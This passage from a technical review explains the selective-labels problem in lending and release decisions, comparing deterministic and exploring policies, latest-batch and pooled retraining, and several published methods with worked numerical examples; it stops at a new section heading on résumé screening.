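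Kilbertus and colleagues argue that lowering the starting cut-off doesn't solve the problem, because any cut-off leaves some applicants unobserved. That seems too pessimistic for this example. Repayment rises with the score, so if the bank starts below the optimal cut-off, it loses nothing by refusing the people it never observes, who are all bad risks. In practice, though, a new bank doesn't know the optimal cut-off. The experiment also stops after one retraining, when the latest-batch and all-data rules are still identical, so it doesn't show whether later batches would have helped a bank that started with too strict a cut-off.

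Other simulations by Kilbertus and colleagues ran for 200 retrainings. In one, the true repayment rate rose steadily with the score along an S-shaped curve, much like the one logistic regression fits. Deterministic policies still settled on the wrong cut-off. Their models fitted the upper part of the curve well but not the lower part, from which they never received data. In another simulation, good applicants fell into two separate ranges of scores with bad risks between them. The deterministic policies settled on a cut-off of about 5, received no data at scores of 4 or below, and never found the lower range.

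More data of the same kind would not have solved this. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that two populations can have identical repayment rates throughout the accepted region and different rates outside it. Every record a lender collects would then be equally likely in both. To tell the populations apart, the lender needs either outcomes from some refused applicants or an assumption from outside the data, such as a limit on how fast the repayment rate can change from one score to the next. The paper's robust method uses such a limit.

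### When the curve has the right shape

A lender can fail to find good applicants even if its model has exactly the right form. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) studies a "greedy" learner, which refits its model on all the outcomes it has seen and accepts everyone whose predicted outcome is above the cut-off. This is the all-data rule with a deterministic policy.

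In their theorem, the outcome is a number, such as the revenue a new employee brings in, plus random noise with a variance of 1. One type of applicant makes up a tenth of the population and has no features in common with anyone else, so other people's outcomes carry no information about this type. The learner starts with a random sample that includes n′ people of this type. Its estimate of their average outcome is unbiased, with a standard error of 1/√n′. If their true average is above the cut-off by no more than one standard error, the estimate has at least a 1 in 10 chance of falling below the cut-off, in which case the learner rejects everyone of this type from then on.

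With n′ = 100, for example, the theorem applies to a type whose true average is up to 0.1 above the cut-off. The loss per person is small because these applicants are only just worth accepting, but the total grows with every round. Jiang and colleagues suggest this could happen in a population of two subgroups whose features barely overlap. A minority whose credit histories are unlike everyone else's might be such a subgroup.

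The harm varies a great deal between real datasets. Jiang and colleagues used ten public datasets to compare the greedy learner with a method that adds a margin for uncertainty to each prediction before applying the cut-off. They measured loss by adding up, over all the wrong decisions, how far each applicant's expected outcome was from the cut-off. In one set of tests, with logistic regression and a cut-off that half of the cases fell below, the margin reduced the loss on German credit data from 35.7 to 20.3 but left it at 23.2 on bank marketing data. They tuned the margin separately for each dataset, which favours their method. Both methods also began with a random 5% of the data, a much better start than records from a strict cut-off.

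### The largest possible error

Valdrighi and colleagues constructed a case, their Proposition 3.1, in which training on accepted applicants gives the worst model available. Each applicant has a single feature x, which is −1 for 90% of people and 1 for the other 10%. Everyone repays, and nobody responds to the model. The model predicts repayment with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

where the parameter θ can be anything from 0 to a fixed limit B. The lender accepts applicants for whom θx is at least 0, which means a predicted probability of at least 50%.

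Suppose first that the lender could see every outcome. Raising θ would improve the predictions for the 10% with x = 1 and worsen them for the 90% with x = −1. The average loss, measured by the usual logistic formula, is

0.9 · log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 · log(1 + e^(−θ))

This increases with θ over the whole permitted range, so the best value of θ is 0. Every applicant then has θx = 0, and the lender accepts them all.

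Suppose the lender sees outcomes only for accepted applicants and starts with any θ above 0. It accepts only people with x = 1, all of whom repay. The loss on their records is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so retraining moves θ to B, as far from the right value of 0 as the range allows. If B = 5, the model gives 90% of applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying, although all of them would repay. Pooling the batches doesn't change this, since every batch collected with θ above 0 contains only people with x = 1.

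The failure depends on an unusually simple model with no intercept, the constant that would let it raise its predictions for everyone at once. Even at the best permitted value of θ, the model gives every applicant only a 50% chance of repaying. With a free intercept, a model trained on the same records would predict repayment for everyone, and the lender would start accepting the other 90% of applicants. The example proves that the error can be as large as possible even if the population doesn't react, but it doesn't show how often large errors occur.

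### What pooling can save

Pooling can protect applicants whom the lender has accepted at some point. In the invented example below, a lender has two batches of data. It estimates the repayment rate of each score band separately and accepts a band if the estimate is at least 70%.

| Score band | First batch | Second batch | Decision from the latest batch | Decision from all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
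| Upper | 180 of 200 repaid | 182 of 200 repaid | 91%, accept | 90.5%, accept |
| Middle | 78 of 100 repaid | 33 of 50 repaid | 66%, refuse | 74%, accept |
| Lower | No loans | No loans | Unknown, refuse | Unknown, refuse |

The two rules lead to different decisions only for the middle band. The example assumes that a band without data stays rejected. The latest-batch lender therefore never lends to the middle band again, because its next batch contains no loans from there. The lower band remains unknown under both rules, however many batches the lender collects.

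The weak second batch may be due to chance. If the true repayment rate in the middle band is 75%, there is about a 10% chance that 33 or fewer of 50 borrowers repay. The latest-batch lender would then give up a profit of 0.05 per loan, or 2.5 per batch of 50, for as long as it refuses the band.

The true rate may instead have fallen to 66%, leaving the pooled estimate out of date. The all-data lender then loses 0.04 per loan. If it makes 50 such loans per batch and 66% are repaid each time, its pooled estimate falls to exactly 70% after three more batches and below 70% after the fourth. By then it has lost 8 in total but has found its mistake. The latest-batch lender's mistake would cost more than 8 after four batches and would continue.

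A lender that drops a band under the latest-batch rule can also restore it later if it kept its old records. But if a band's pooled rate falls below 70%, the lender stops lending there and the pooled rate no longer changes, so pooling gives the band no lasting protection.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested a limited form of pooling in a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants per batch and 400 retrainings. Unlike in their proposition, credit scores changed in response to the model. Training on accepted applicants from the last three batches gave almost the same results as training on those from the latest batch alone, and they concluded that data from earlier policies do not help with selective labels. Their result fits the lower band in the table, where pooling does not help. It is weaker evidence about the middle band, because batches of 100,000 applicants leave little random noise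 for pooling to reduce. Three batches are also much less data than the full history.

### Why small groups are more exposed

Chance has more influence on a small batch. Suppose that a group's true repayment rate is 75% and the break-even rate is 70%, so the group is worth accepting. If the latest batch contains 20 loans to the group, the observed rate falls below 70% about 21% of the time. With 200 loans, it does so about 4.5% of the time. Under the same rule, the lender is therefore almost five times as likely to drop a group with 20 loans as a group with 200 loans that repays equally often.

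Under the latest-batch rule, the chance that a group has been dropped grows with each retraining, because the lender judges the group again on a new batch and never reconsiders a group it has rejected. The table shows the approximate chance that the lender has dropped each group after one, five and ten batches. These figures are calculated for illustration, not measured, again assuming that the lender estimates each group separately and that a group without data stays rejected.

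| Batches so far | 20 loans per batch, latest batch | 20 loans per batch, all data | 200 loans per batch, latest batch | 200 loans per batch, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 70% | 34% | 21% | 5% |
| 10 | 91% | 36% | 37% | 5% |

Under the latest-batch rule, the lender will almost certainly drop the small group eventually, even though the group hasn't changed. Under the all-data rule, most of the risk comes in the first few batches, when the record is short. If the lender is still lending to the group after those, its estimate for the group becomes steadier with each batch. But it still wrongly and permanently drops the small group more than a third of the time.

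A model that shares information between groups would reduce the danger. If members of the small group repay at about the same rate as other people with similar scores, a policy based on a single curve fitted to everyone can keep accepting them. The calculation is most relevant to groups with unusual features, like the separate type of applicant in Jiang and colleagues' theorem.

### When it makes sense to stop lending

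A lender could protect small groups by being more lenient with them at first. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) works out how lenient the lender should be in the simplest case, where applicants have no features to tell them apart, as within a single score band. The lender keeps all past outcomes and updates its estimate of the repayment rate after each loan. It aims to maximise total profit, counting future profit for less than present profit.

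The best policy in this case is deterministic. The lender accepts applicants while the estimated rate is above a cut-off and stops for good when the rate falls below it. The cut-off starts below c and rises towards it as the lender collects more outcomes. An estimated rate of 66% might therefore justify more lending after 20 loans but not after 2,000.

Early loans provide information as well as profit. For example, a new band might repay at either 80% or 55%, with equal probability. The expected rate is 67.5%, so a lender that considers only the next loan refuses the band. But a trial of 100 loans has an expected loss of only 2.5 and will almost certainly show which rate is true. If the band is good, each later batch of 100 loans earns 10. The expected gain is therefore 5 per later batch, so one such batch more than covers the trial's expected loss unless the lender discounts the future very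 heavily.

Wei's result also means that even the best policy sometimes permanently refuses a good band after an unlucky run, because the expected benefit of further testing no longer covers its cost. Such a refusal is therefore not always a sign of bad design. The greedy rules in the earlier examples stop testing too soon because they leave out the value of information.

Wei shows that if the lender instead cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future, with no discounting, the best policies always give applicants some chance of acceptance, however poor the record. The cost of any one test loan has no effect on such a long average, but wrongly giving up on a good band lowers it permanently.

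## Policies that accept some applicants at random, and how the two ways compared

A lender can avoid getting stuck at a fixed cut-off by giving every kind of applicant some chance of a loan. *Improving Consequential Decision Making under Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, calls such a policy "exploring".

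The simplest exploring policy accepts or rejects each applicant on a coin flip. Its records represent the whole population, but it is expensive. In the earlier example with an upper and a middle score band, the best policy earns 0.075 per applicant. The coin flip loses 0.0225 per applicant if the other 40% of applicants, who are bad risks, repay 40% of the time.

A much smaller chance of acceptance is enough in principle. Acceptance doesn't even have to be random, according to *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021), a doctoral thesis that includes the same work. For example, a lender could accept every n-th applicant regardless of score.

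### Why any positive chance is enough

Proposition 4 concerns a lender that starts with an exploring policy π₀. The lender can work out the utility of any other policy from the records gathered under π₀. On those records, exploring policies can come arbitrarily close to the utility of the optimal policy π*, but cannot exceed it.

Exploring policies can only approach the optimum because π* refuses some applicants with certainty and so is not exploring. The proof uses a series of policies that accept everyone π* accepts and everyone else with probability 1/n. In the example above, such a policy earns 0.075 − 0.12/n per applicant, which is 0.015 for n = 2, 0.069 for n = 20 and 0.0738 for n = 100. Lending to one in 20 of the bad risks therefore costs this lender 8% of its maximum profit.

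The proposition describes what a lender could learn from unlimited records. It doesn't give the number of loans needed, which can be very large when the chance of acceptance is small.

### Reweighting a handful of loans

The proof relies on dividing by the propensity, as in the earlier correction for pooled records. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. To estimate the utility of a new policy π from N applications decided under π₀, the lender calculates

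u(π) ≈ (1/N) · Σ [π(xᵢ) / π₀(xᵢ)] · (yᵢ − c)

where the sum covers only the loans it granted. The table shows an invented batch of ten applications in which every borrower repaid. The new policy would accept everyone, so each weight is 1/π₀(x).

| Score band | Applicants | Propensity | Loans granted | Weight per loan | Weighted profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 5 | 0.8 | 4 | 1.25 | 4 × 1.25 × 0.3 = 1.5 |
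| Lower | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 1 × 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 |

The estimate is 3/10, or 0.3 per applicant. For a policy that accepts everyone in the upper band and half of the lower band, the lower-band loan has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the estimate is 0.225.

The method is right on average because an applicant in the lower band has a one in five chance of entering the records and counts five times if recorded. But the estimate from a single batch can be far off. If the one lower-band borrower had defaulted, that loan would have contributed −3.5 instead of 1.5, and the estimate for accepting everyone would have been −0.2 instead of 0.3.

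The formula printed by Kilbertus and colleagues averages over granted loans instead of applicants. In the example, this would give 0.6, twice the correct figure. The error inflates the utility of every policy by the same factor, so it doesn't change which policy looks best. But it can distort comparisons of acceptance rates between groups. If π₀ accepted half of one group and a quarter of another, the error would double the first group's estimated rate and quadruple the second's. A lender can avoid this by dividing by the number of applicants in each group.

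### The cost of small propensities

For applicants of one kind, accepted with propensity p, the variance contributed by each applicant is

E[(y − c)²]/p − (E[y − c])²

If they repay 75% of the time and c = 0.7, this is 0.19/p − 0.0025, and the true profit is 0.05 per loan. The next table shows how many of these applicants the lender needs to see before the standard error of its profit estimate falls to 0.025, half of the true profit.

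| Propensity | Weight per loan | Applicants needed | Loans among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 600 | about 300 |
| 0.2 | 5 | about 1,500 | about 300 |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 30,400 | about 300 |

The lender needs about 300 loans in every case. A lower propensity makes each batch of tests cheaper, but the lender waits longer for the answer.

If 1,000 of these applicants apply in each batch and the lender accepts 1% of them, an estimate from the latest batch uses about ten loans. Its standard error is 0.14, almost three times the profit the lender is trying to detect. After 30 batches, an estimate from all the data has a standard error of 0.025. A lender that explores very little therefore has a strong reason to keep its old records, as long as the population stays the same.

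### The learning algorithm

Kilbertus and colleagues turn the proposition into a procedure that a lender could repeat at each retraining:

1. Decide N applications with the current policy, accepting each applicant with the probability the policy gives.
2. Store the features, group and outcome of everyone accepted.
3. Copy the current policy's parameters as the starting point for the new policy, and draw a small random sample of the stored loans.
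4. For each loan in the sample, draw a new hypothetical decision from the policy in training. If it is a refusal, skip the loan. Otherwise, weight the loan by 1 divided by the propensity under which the lender originally granted it.
5. Use the weighted loans to estimate which change in the parameters would most improve the objective, and take a small step in that direction. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with fresh samples a set number of times.
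6. Deploy the new policy and return to step 1.

The objective is utility minus a penalty for unequal treatment:

v(π) = u(π) − (λ/2) · (b₀ − b₁)²

For demographic parity, b₀ and b₁ are the two groups' acceptance rates. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and when λ = 0, only profit counts. If the rates are 60% and 40% and λ = 1, the penalty is 0.02 per applicant. Halving the gap to 10 points cuts the penalty to 0.005. Proposition 4 covers this objective as well as utility without the penalty.

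### Logistic and semi-logistic policies

The experiments use two kinds of exploring policy. Both compute a number s by multiplying each of an applicant's features by a learned weight and adding the results to a constant. The logistic policy accepts the applicant with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is 88% for s = 2, 50% for s = 0 and 12% for s = −2.

In this policy, a loan pulls the parameters by an amount proportional to (y − c)(1 − π_new)/π_old. At the start of an update, the two policies are the same. A repaid loan to someone with a propensity of 0.2 then has a pull of 0.3 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.2, but it gets through step 4 only one time in five, so its average pull is 0.24. At a propensity of 0.8, the average is only 0.06. Defaults pull the other way, by 0.56 and 0.14 on average. The outcomes of people the policy was unlikely to accept therefore move it the most.

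A logistic policy sometimes refuses applicants who are predicted to be profitable, which Kilbertus and colleagues note may look wasteful to a bank and unfair to the applicant. The semi-logistic policy avoids these refusals by accepting everyone with s of at least 0 and using the logistic probability for everyone else. An applicant whose logistic probability is 80% therefore always gets a loan, while one at 30% still has a 30% chance.

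Small changes in the parameters don't alter the decision for someone accepted outright, so defaults by these people don't directly influence the new policy. The formula also omits the jump in acceptance probability from 50% to 100% at s = 0, although moving that jump changes profit. Kilbertus and colleagues call their estimate of the best direction unbiased for both policies. This is true for the logistic policy, apart from the constant factor above, but not strictly true for the semi-logistic one.

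Neither policy guarantees a useful amount of exploration. Profit is highest when the lender accepts everyone above break-even and nobody below, so training tends to push s towards large positive and negative values. At s = −10, the chance of acceptance is about 1 in 22,000. Such a policy still meets the definition of exploring, but a lender could go years without lending to an applicant of that kind.

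*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) considers policies that target exploration by raising an applicant's chance of a loan when the prediction about them is uncertain, as it often is for groups with little data. In the paper's simulations, a simple version with no fairness penalty improved fairness measures without reducing utility.

### Two invented populations

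Kilbertus and colleagues first tested the algorithm on simulated applicants with a single score and two equally common groups. The policies used the score but not the group. They compared the algorithm with a deterministic policy that fits a logistic regression to the repayment records and accepts everyone whose predicted probability of repayment is at least c. They retrained each method 200 times under both the iterative and the aggregated rule, and reported medians over 30 runs. At each step, all the methods were given the same applicants, but each received outcomes only for the people it accepted.

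In the first population, where repayment rose steadily with the score, the exploring policies found the best cut-off, which the deterministic ones had missed. Compared with the optimal policy, the gap in acceptance rates between the groups was larger under the deterministic policies and about the same or smaller under the exploring ones.

In the second population, where bad risks lay between two ranges of good applicants, the exploring policies found the best single cut-off. Their utility was still below the optimum, because a policy with a single cut-off can't accept both ranges and mostly refuse the people between them. Higher utility also came with a larger gap between the groups, so exploration doesn't produce demographic parity by itself.

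In both populations the exploring policies also had higher effective utility, so they earned more even after counting the cost of their test loans. But testing was unusually cheap in the first population. The cost c was about 0.142 there, so test loans broke even if only one in seven such borrowers repaid. In the second population c was 0.55. Each test would cost more for a lender that needs 70% of its borrowers to repay.

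The exploring policies also differ from the deterministic ones in two ways. They accept some people at random, and they train directly for profit instead of training to predict repayment. Kilbertus and colleagues conclude that learning to predict is worse than learning to decide, but their experiments include no predictive model trained on randomly accepted, reweighted applicants. Such a model might close much of the gap in the first population, where a logistic curve is close to the true probability of repayment. In the second population, a logistic prediction model could choose a poor cut-off even with complete data.

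The researchers chose the settings by hand over a few rounds of trials, and the settings differ between experiments. For the second population, for instance, they cut the training step size by a fifth after every 30 retrainings. A bank could not tune its method this way because it can run its sequence of policies only once.

### Release decisions in the COMPAS data

The third experiment uses real records of people screened with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, compiled the records, which cover people screened in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They include each person's criminal history and whether police rearrested them within two years.

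In the simulation, a policy decides whether to release each person, and the outcome is known only for people who are released. The utility is 0.4 for releasing someone who is not rearrested, −0.6 for releasing someone who is rearrested, and 0 for detention. The text describes y as rearrest, but the utility formula makes sense only if y = 1 means no rearrest. The two groups are people recorded as white and everyone else, and the policies do not use this attribute as an input. At each of 200 steps, the policy decides 4,096 cases drawn with replacement from 80% of the data. The researchers measured the results on the other 20%.

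Without a fairness penalty, the deterministic policies had slightly higher utility at first, but the exploring policies soon overtook them. The exploring policies had higher effective utility after step 100. They also had consistently smaller gaps in release rates between the two groups.

The evidence that the two policies differ is stronger for fairness than for utility. In the earlier version of their work, Kilbertus and colleagues compared 50 runs of each method and found no significant difference in final utility between the logistic and deterministic policies, but the difference in the groups' release rates was significant (p < 1.1 × 10⁻⁵).

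The delay is a practical problem. Lee and colleagues, who include Kilbertus, point out that the random policies do not overtake the deterministic one until step 50. They give this as a reason for caution about such methods, along with the legal risks of random decisions. An organisation that retrained every month would need more than four years to reach step 50 and more than eight to reach step 100. The simulated court has made about 205,000 decisions by step 50 and about 410,000 by step 100.

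The deterministic policies also had a better start than they would in many real cases, because all the methods began from a model trained on 500 randomly sampled people whose outcomes were all known. An organisation whose starting records come from a strict cut-off has no such sample, and without it the deterministic policies might have done much worse.

Kilbertus acknowledges the more basic limit that the experiment treats the COMPAS data as the truth about everyone, when the data probably have selective labels too. Real judges had already decided whom to release, and people missing from the dataset for that reason remain missing in the simulation, however much the policies explore. A court would have to deploy an exploring policy to learn about them.

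### The price of equal acceptance rates

Kilbertus and colleagues also raised the penalty λ in stages, from about 0.3 to 10,000 in the two simulated populations. In both, the final exploring policies reached exact demographic parity once λ was large enough, but utility and effective utility fell. The COMPAS results showed the same pattern.

An exploring lender can estimate acceptance rates and repayments for people it usually refuses, so it can also pursue equality of opportunity. One draft of the paper tests a penalty under that name, but the penalty compares the share of each group who both receive a loan and repay it, rather than the acceptance rate among people who would repay. In the lending example that introduced the two fairness measures, the draft's measure would be 48% for group A and 40% for group B, although creditworthy applicants in group B had a better chance of a loan. The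 draft's measure and equality of opportunity agree on what counts as equal only when the same share of each group would repay.

### Latest batch against all data

Kilbertus and colleagues trained every method under both rules, but neither the paper nor the thesis ranks the rules in its text. Their conclusions compare exploring policies with deterministic ones. On COMPAS, the thesis reports smaller gaps in release rates for all the exploring policies, with no exception for either rule. This suggests that exploration helped whichever records the policies learned from, but it doesn't establish which rule gave higher utility or smaller gaps.

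These experiments would also be a weak test of the choice between training on the latest batch and training on all accumulated data. In the simulated populations, each batch contains 32,768 or 4,096 applicants for a policy with only two parameters, so the latest batch alone leaves little noise for older data to reduce. The population never changes, so old outcomes never become misleading. Warm starts also carry some information from earlier batches into the exploring policies, even under the iterative rule. The COMPAS dataset has only several thousand people, so each person appears many times over 200 steps, and pooling mostly adds repeated cases.

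The closest thing to a recommendation is Kilbertus's suggestion that a lender combining data from several past policies should favour recent ones that resemble the policy in training. Loans granted under a very different policy may need very large weights, which increase variance. The suggestion amounts to a short window or a similarity rule, somewhere between training on the latest batch and training on all accumulated data.

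However, discarding old data can also lead to large weights if exploration fades. Suppose a lender's propensity to approve one kind of applicant was 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 in five successive batches of equal size. If the lender trains only on the latest batch, it will probably have no loans to such applicants, and any it does have will count 1,000 times. If it trains on all five batches, the average propensity is about 0.072, so each loan counts about 14 times.

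A hypothetical score band shows how the choice of training data might matter for a smaller lender that keeps exploring. In each batch, 100 people from the band apply. The lender accepts all of them if it estimates their repayment rate to be at least 70%, and otherwise accepts ten as a test. It estimates the band's rate separately and retrains from scratch.

Under the latest-batch rule, the lender no longer drops a good band forever, as it would with a fixed cut-off. If the true rate is 75%, a full batch of 100 loans falls below 70% about one time in ten, and the next ten test loans bring the band back about 78% of the time. Over a long run, the lender mostly refuses this good band in about 12% of batches. If the true rate is 60%, ten test loans still reach 70% about 38% of the time, and the lender lends to the whole band in about 28% of batches. These errors continue indefinitely because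 each decision rests on one small sample.

Under the all-data rule, the lender's record of the band grows by at least ten loans per batch. Once the record has 1,000 loans, the lender's chance of misjudging either band is well under 0.1%. So if the population stays fixed, exploration lets the all-data lender settle on the right decision, while the latest-batch lender keeps changing its decision.

The advantage can reverse if the population changes. Suppose the band repays at 75% for 50 batches, while the all-data lender accepts everyone, and then the rate drops to 60%. The lender's pooled estimate takes 26 more batches to fall below 70%, and the lender loses 260 in that time. The latest-batch lender would lose only about 97 over the same batches, despite its repeated mistakes.

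## Other ways to fill in missing outcomes, and who bears the cost

The exploring policies of Kilbertus and colleagues learn nothing from the applicants they reject. They may also lend to people who are very unlikely to repay, and they do not limit the losses in any one batch. Later methods address these weaknesses and differ in how they use old records.

### Learning from rejected applicants' features

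A lender still has the application forms of people it refuses, and at a strict lender these forms make up most of the data. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) proposes FairAll, a method that learns from these forms as well as from granted loans.

FairAll uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which the first compresses an applicant's features into a few numbers and the second is trained to reconstruct the features from those numbers. Neither task requires a repayment record, so both networks can also train on rejected applicants. The second network also receives the applicant's group directly, so encoding the group in the compressed numbers does little to improve the reconstruction. A policy then decides from the compressed numbers alone, with some randomness, so it is still an exploring policy.

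The networks also learn to predict utility. A refusal earns 0 by definition, so every applicant has a known utility and most of the training needs no correction for selection. But this zero doesn't show whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. That information comes from a separate classifier, which trains only on accepted applicants and uses inverse propensity weighting. The forms help the lender generalise from its loans, but they can't replace those loans. If a fixed cut-off always excluded low scorers, their forms would look the same whether 40% or 80% of them would have repaid.

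FairAll appears to follow the latest-batch rule with a warm start. At each step, its networks start from their previous parameters and train on the new batch of accepted and rejected applicants.

Rateike and colleagues tested their method for 200 steps on a credit dataset, a survey of medical spending and COMPAS, starting from a policy that accepted only 10 to 18% of people. On COMPAS, the method's effective utility was 6.2 per 100 people, compared with 3.6 for Kilbertus and colleagues' logistic policy with a fairness penalty. It was 8.0 compared with 6.8 on the medical data, and 20.3 compared with 19.4 on the credit data, where the difference was no larger than the variation between runs. The method's average gap in acceptance rates during learning was also slightly smaller on all three datasets.

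The gain in utility seems to come from including the rejected applicants. A version of the method that left them out during the 200 steps had a utility of only 2.3, 5.6 and 16.3 on the three datasets, lower than the simpler logistic policy on each.

Rateike and colleagues also make the strong assumption that the quality a decision ought to reward, such as a student's potential, is equally common in every group, and that differences in recorded outcomes reflect bias. They advise anyone using their method to check this. In lending, members of a poorer group might really default more often because they have less money to fall back on, and a policy that treated the difference as bias would give them more loans they couldn't repay.

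### Testing only just below the cut-off

Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration*, limit how far below the cut-off a lender explores. In their basic model, each applicant has one score. The scores of people who would repay follow one curve, and the scores of people who would default follow another. The lender knows the shape of each curve but not its exact position. For each batch, it does the following:

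1. It sets the cut-off that would produce the fewest wrong decisions if its current estimates were right.
2. It sets a lower limit so that, by its current estimate, half of the defaulters between the limit and the cut-off score below a chosen reference point and half above it.
3. It accepts everyone above the cut-off, a random share of the people in the band below it, and nobody below the limit.
4. It finds the median score of the actual defaulters in the band and makes this its new reference point.

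Suppose a lender believes that defaulters' scores are normally distributed around 560 with a standard deviation of 50. Its cut-off is 620, and it uses the centre of the distribution as its reference point, so the lower limit is 500, as far below the centre as the cut-off is above it. If the true centre is 540, the median defaulter between 500 and 620 will score about 550, and the lender moves its estimate there. With the same cut-off, the limit falls to 480 and the next batch gives an estimate of about 544.

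The lender can make exploration less risky by choosing a higher reference point. If it used the 60th percentile of the curve instead of the centre, the first lower limit would be about 536 rather than 500.

This is close to the latest-batch rule, because each new estimate comes from the defaulters in the newest batch, and older batches affect it only through the cut-off and limit they led to.

In simulations, Yang and colleagues compared the method with a policy that could accept anyone below the cut-off. The unrestricted policy corrected its estimates faster and made fewer wrong decisions overall, but the restricted method did better when mistakes about people far from the cut-off were given more weight. The restricted method therefore suits a lender for whom lending to a very risky applicant is much worse than lending to a marginal one.

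They also tested it on census records, using an income above $50,000 as a proxy for creditworthiness. The estimates started from 2.5% of the data and improved for both white and non-white people. However, the dataset contained only 1,080 non-white people with high incomes, and the estimate for them was still wrong when the records ran out. It became accurate only after the researchers added synthetic records to that group.

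Fairness rules can slow this kind of learning. In the example, lowering a group's cut-off from 620 to 600 raises the lower limit from 500 to 520, so the band shrinks from 120 points to 80. The group gets more loans, but the lender takes longer to correct its estimates for that group.

People below the limit cannot get a loan, so the lender relies on the assumed shape of the curve to describe them. The proof that the estimates converge requires curves with a single peak. In Kilbertus and colleagues' second simulated population, where good applicants fell into two separate ranges, a lender using this method could miss the lower range entirely.

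### A cap on bad loans

A bank may reject any exploration that could cause heavy losses in a single year. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) therefore limits the share of accepted applicants who default in each batch. ("Partial feedback" is another name for selective labels.) The method applies a trained classifier to the kinds of applicant that the lender has had enough chances to observe, and accepts a limited number of test cases from the kinds it knows little about.

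If the cap is α and the classifier keeps bad loans among familiar applicants to a share a, the lender can make this many test loans for every n ordinary ones:

n · (α − a)/(1 − α)

If the cap is 15% and 7.5% of ordinary loans go bad (a = 7.5%), a lender with 100 ordinary loans can make about 8.8 test loans. Even if all the test loans default, there are 7.5 + 8.8 = 16.3 bad loans out of 108.8, which is 15%. The number of test loans therefore depends on how well the lender's ordinary loans perform, and a lender already at its cap can't make any.

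The lender can give more test loans to people the classifier rates highly. It can also adjust the draw so that each group's share of the test loans is close to its share of the unfamiliar applicants.

This method uses the all-data rule, training the classifier on every outcome so far, with weights that make the familiar part of the data representative of the population. Once a kind of applicant counts as familiar, it stays familiar, which is reasonable only if the population does not change.

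Keswani and colleagues compared several methods on a German credit dataset and on California census records, again using income in place of repayment. A good decision earned 200 and a bad one lost 500. The table gives average revenue per batch, in thousands, and the average share of accepted people who were bad risks.

| Method | Census revenue | Census bad share | German revenue | German bad share |
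|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keswani and colleagues, with fairness constraints | 74.1 | 15% | 8.8 | 11% |
| Fair classifier without exploration | 71.1 | 14% | 8.7 | 13% |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | 44.9 | 12% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Yang and colleagues | −14.7 | 35% | −1.7 | 29% |
| Rateike and colleagues | −17.2 | 12% | 2.2 | 25% |
| Classifier trained on unbiased data | 75.7 | 14% | 9.7 | 15% |

FairAll's average share of bad risks was low, but it lost money on the census data because it accepted many bad risks in the first few batches. A lender that went out of business during those batches would never benefit from the later ones.

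The rankings are uncertain, because FairAll earned more than Kilbertus and colleagues' policy in its own authors' experiments but much less here. The two sets of experiments differ in data, costs and starting policy, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than competing methods.

The table also shows little financial benefit from exploration itself. The fair classifier without exploration earned almost as much as the new method on both datasets, and the difference on the census data is well within the standard error of 12.2. The fairness result is stronger. On the census data, the gap between racial groups in the acceptance rate of qualified people was 6 percentage points with the new method and 11 without exploration, although these figures also varied a lot.

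### Bounds in place of outcomes

A lender can also train on a range of possible outcomes for the people it refuses. Valdrighi and colleagues propose one such method in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, which also shows how badly training only on accepted applicants can fail. For each refused applicant, the lender calculates the lowest and highest plausible chance of repayment, l and u. It then trains on the real outcomes of accepted applicants and a pessimistic estimate of the prediction error for refused applicants.

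The bounds come from a limit on how quickly the repayment rate can change with an applicant's features. Suppose the rate can change by at most 0.2 percentage points for each point of credit score. The latest policy accepts people who score 650 or more, and those at 650 repay 78% of the time. An applicant at 600 is 50 points away, so their chance of repaying is between 68% and 88%. If an earlier policy accepted people at 620, and 75% of them repaid, those records narrow the range for the applicant at 600 to between 71% and 79%. A lender that breaks even at 70% can then conclude from the old batch that such applicants are worth accepting, even though it has never lent at that score.

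This method combines the two retraining rules. The lender retrains on the latest batch, including the features of people it refused, but calculates the bounds from everyone it has ever accepted, so an old loan can be useful even if it isn't in the training set.

For a linear score and the usual logistic loss, the parameters after one retraining differ from those the lender would get with every outcome by at most

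(R/γ) · E[(1 − d)(u − l)]

Here d is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for refused ones, R is the largest possible size of an applicant's features, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If the lender refuses half of its applicants and knows nothing about them, the bounds are 0 and 1, and the average is 0.5. If the bounds are instead 8 percentage points apart, the average falls to 0.04.

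Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in the lending simulation where pooling three batches had not helped. The average distance between the bounds for refused applicants quickly fell to about 10 percentage points and eventually to 8, with bounds of roughly 16% and 24%. The trained model ended up closer than any of the alternatives to the model a lender with complete outcomes would have ended up with. But the researchers compared bounds based on the full history only with bounds of 0 and 1, so the experiment doesn't show how much the older batches added to the latest one.

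The main difficulty is choosing the limit on how fast repayment can change. In the simulation, setting it 50% too high or too low had no visible effect on the final prediction error. However, a lender with a fixed cut-off can't estimate the limit from accepted applicants alone, because repayment may fall much faster below the cut-off than above it. To estimate the limit from data, Valdrighi and colleagues used a small set of randomly accepted applicants. So the lender still needs either some exploration or an assumption from elsewhere.

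The old records are safe to use in this experiment because the repayment rate at a given score never changes. If that rate could change as the policy changed, the lender would have to widen the bounds from old batches, and the wider bounds would be less informative.

### Evidence from résumé screening

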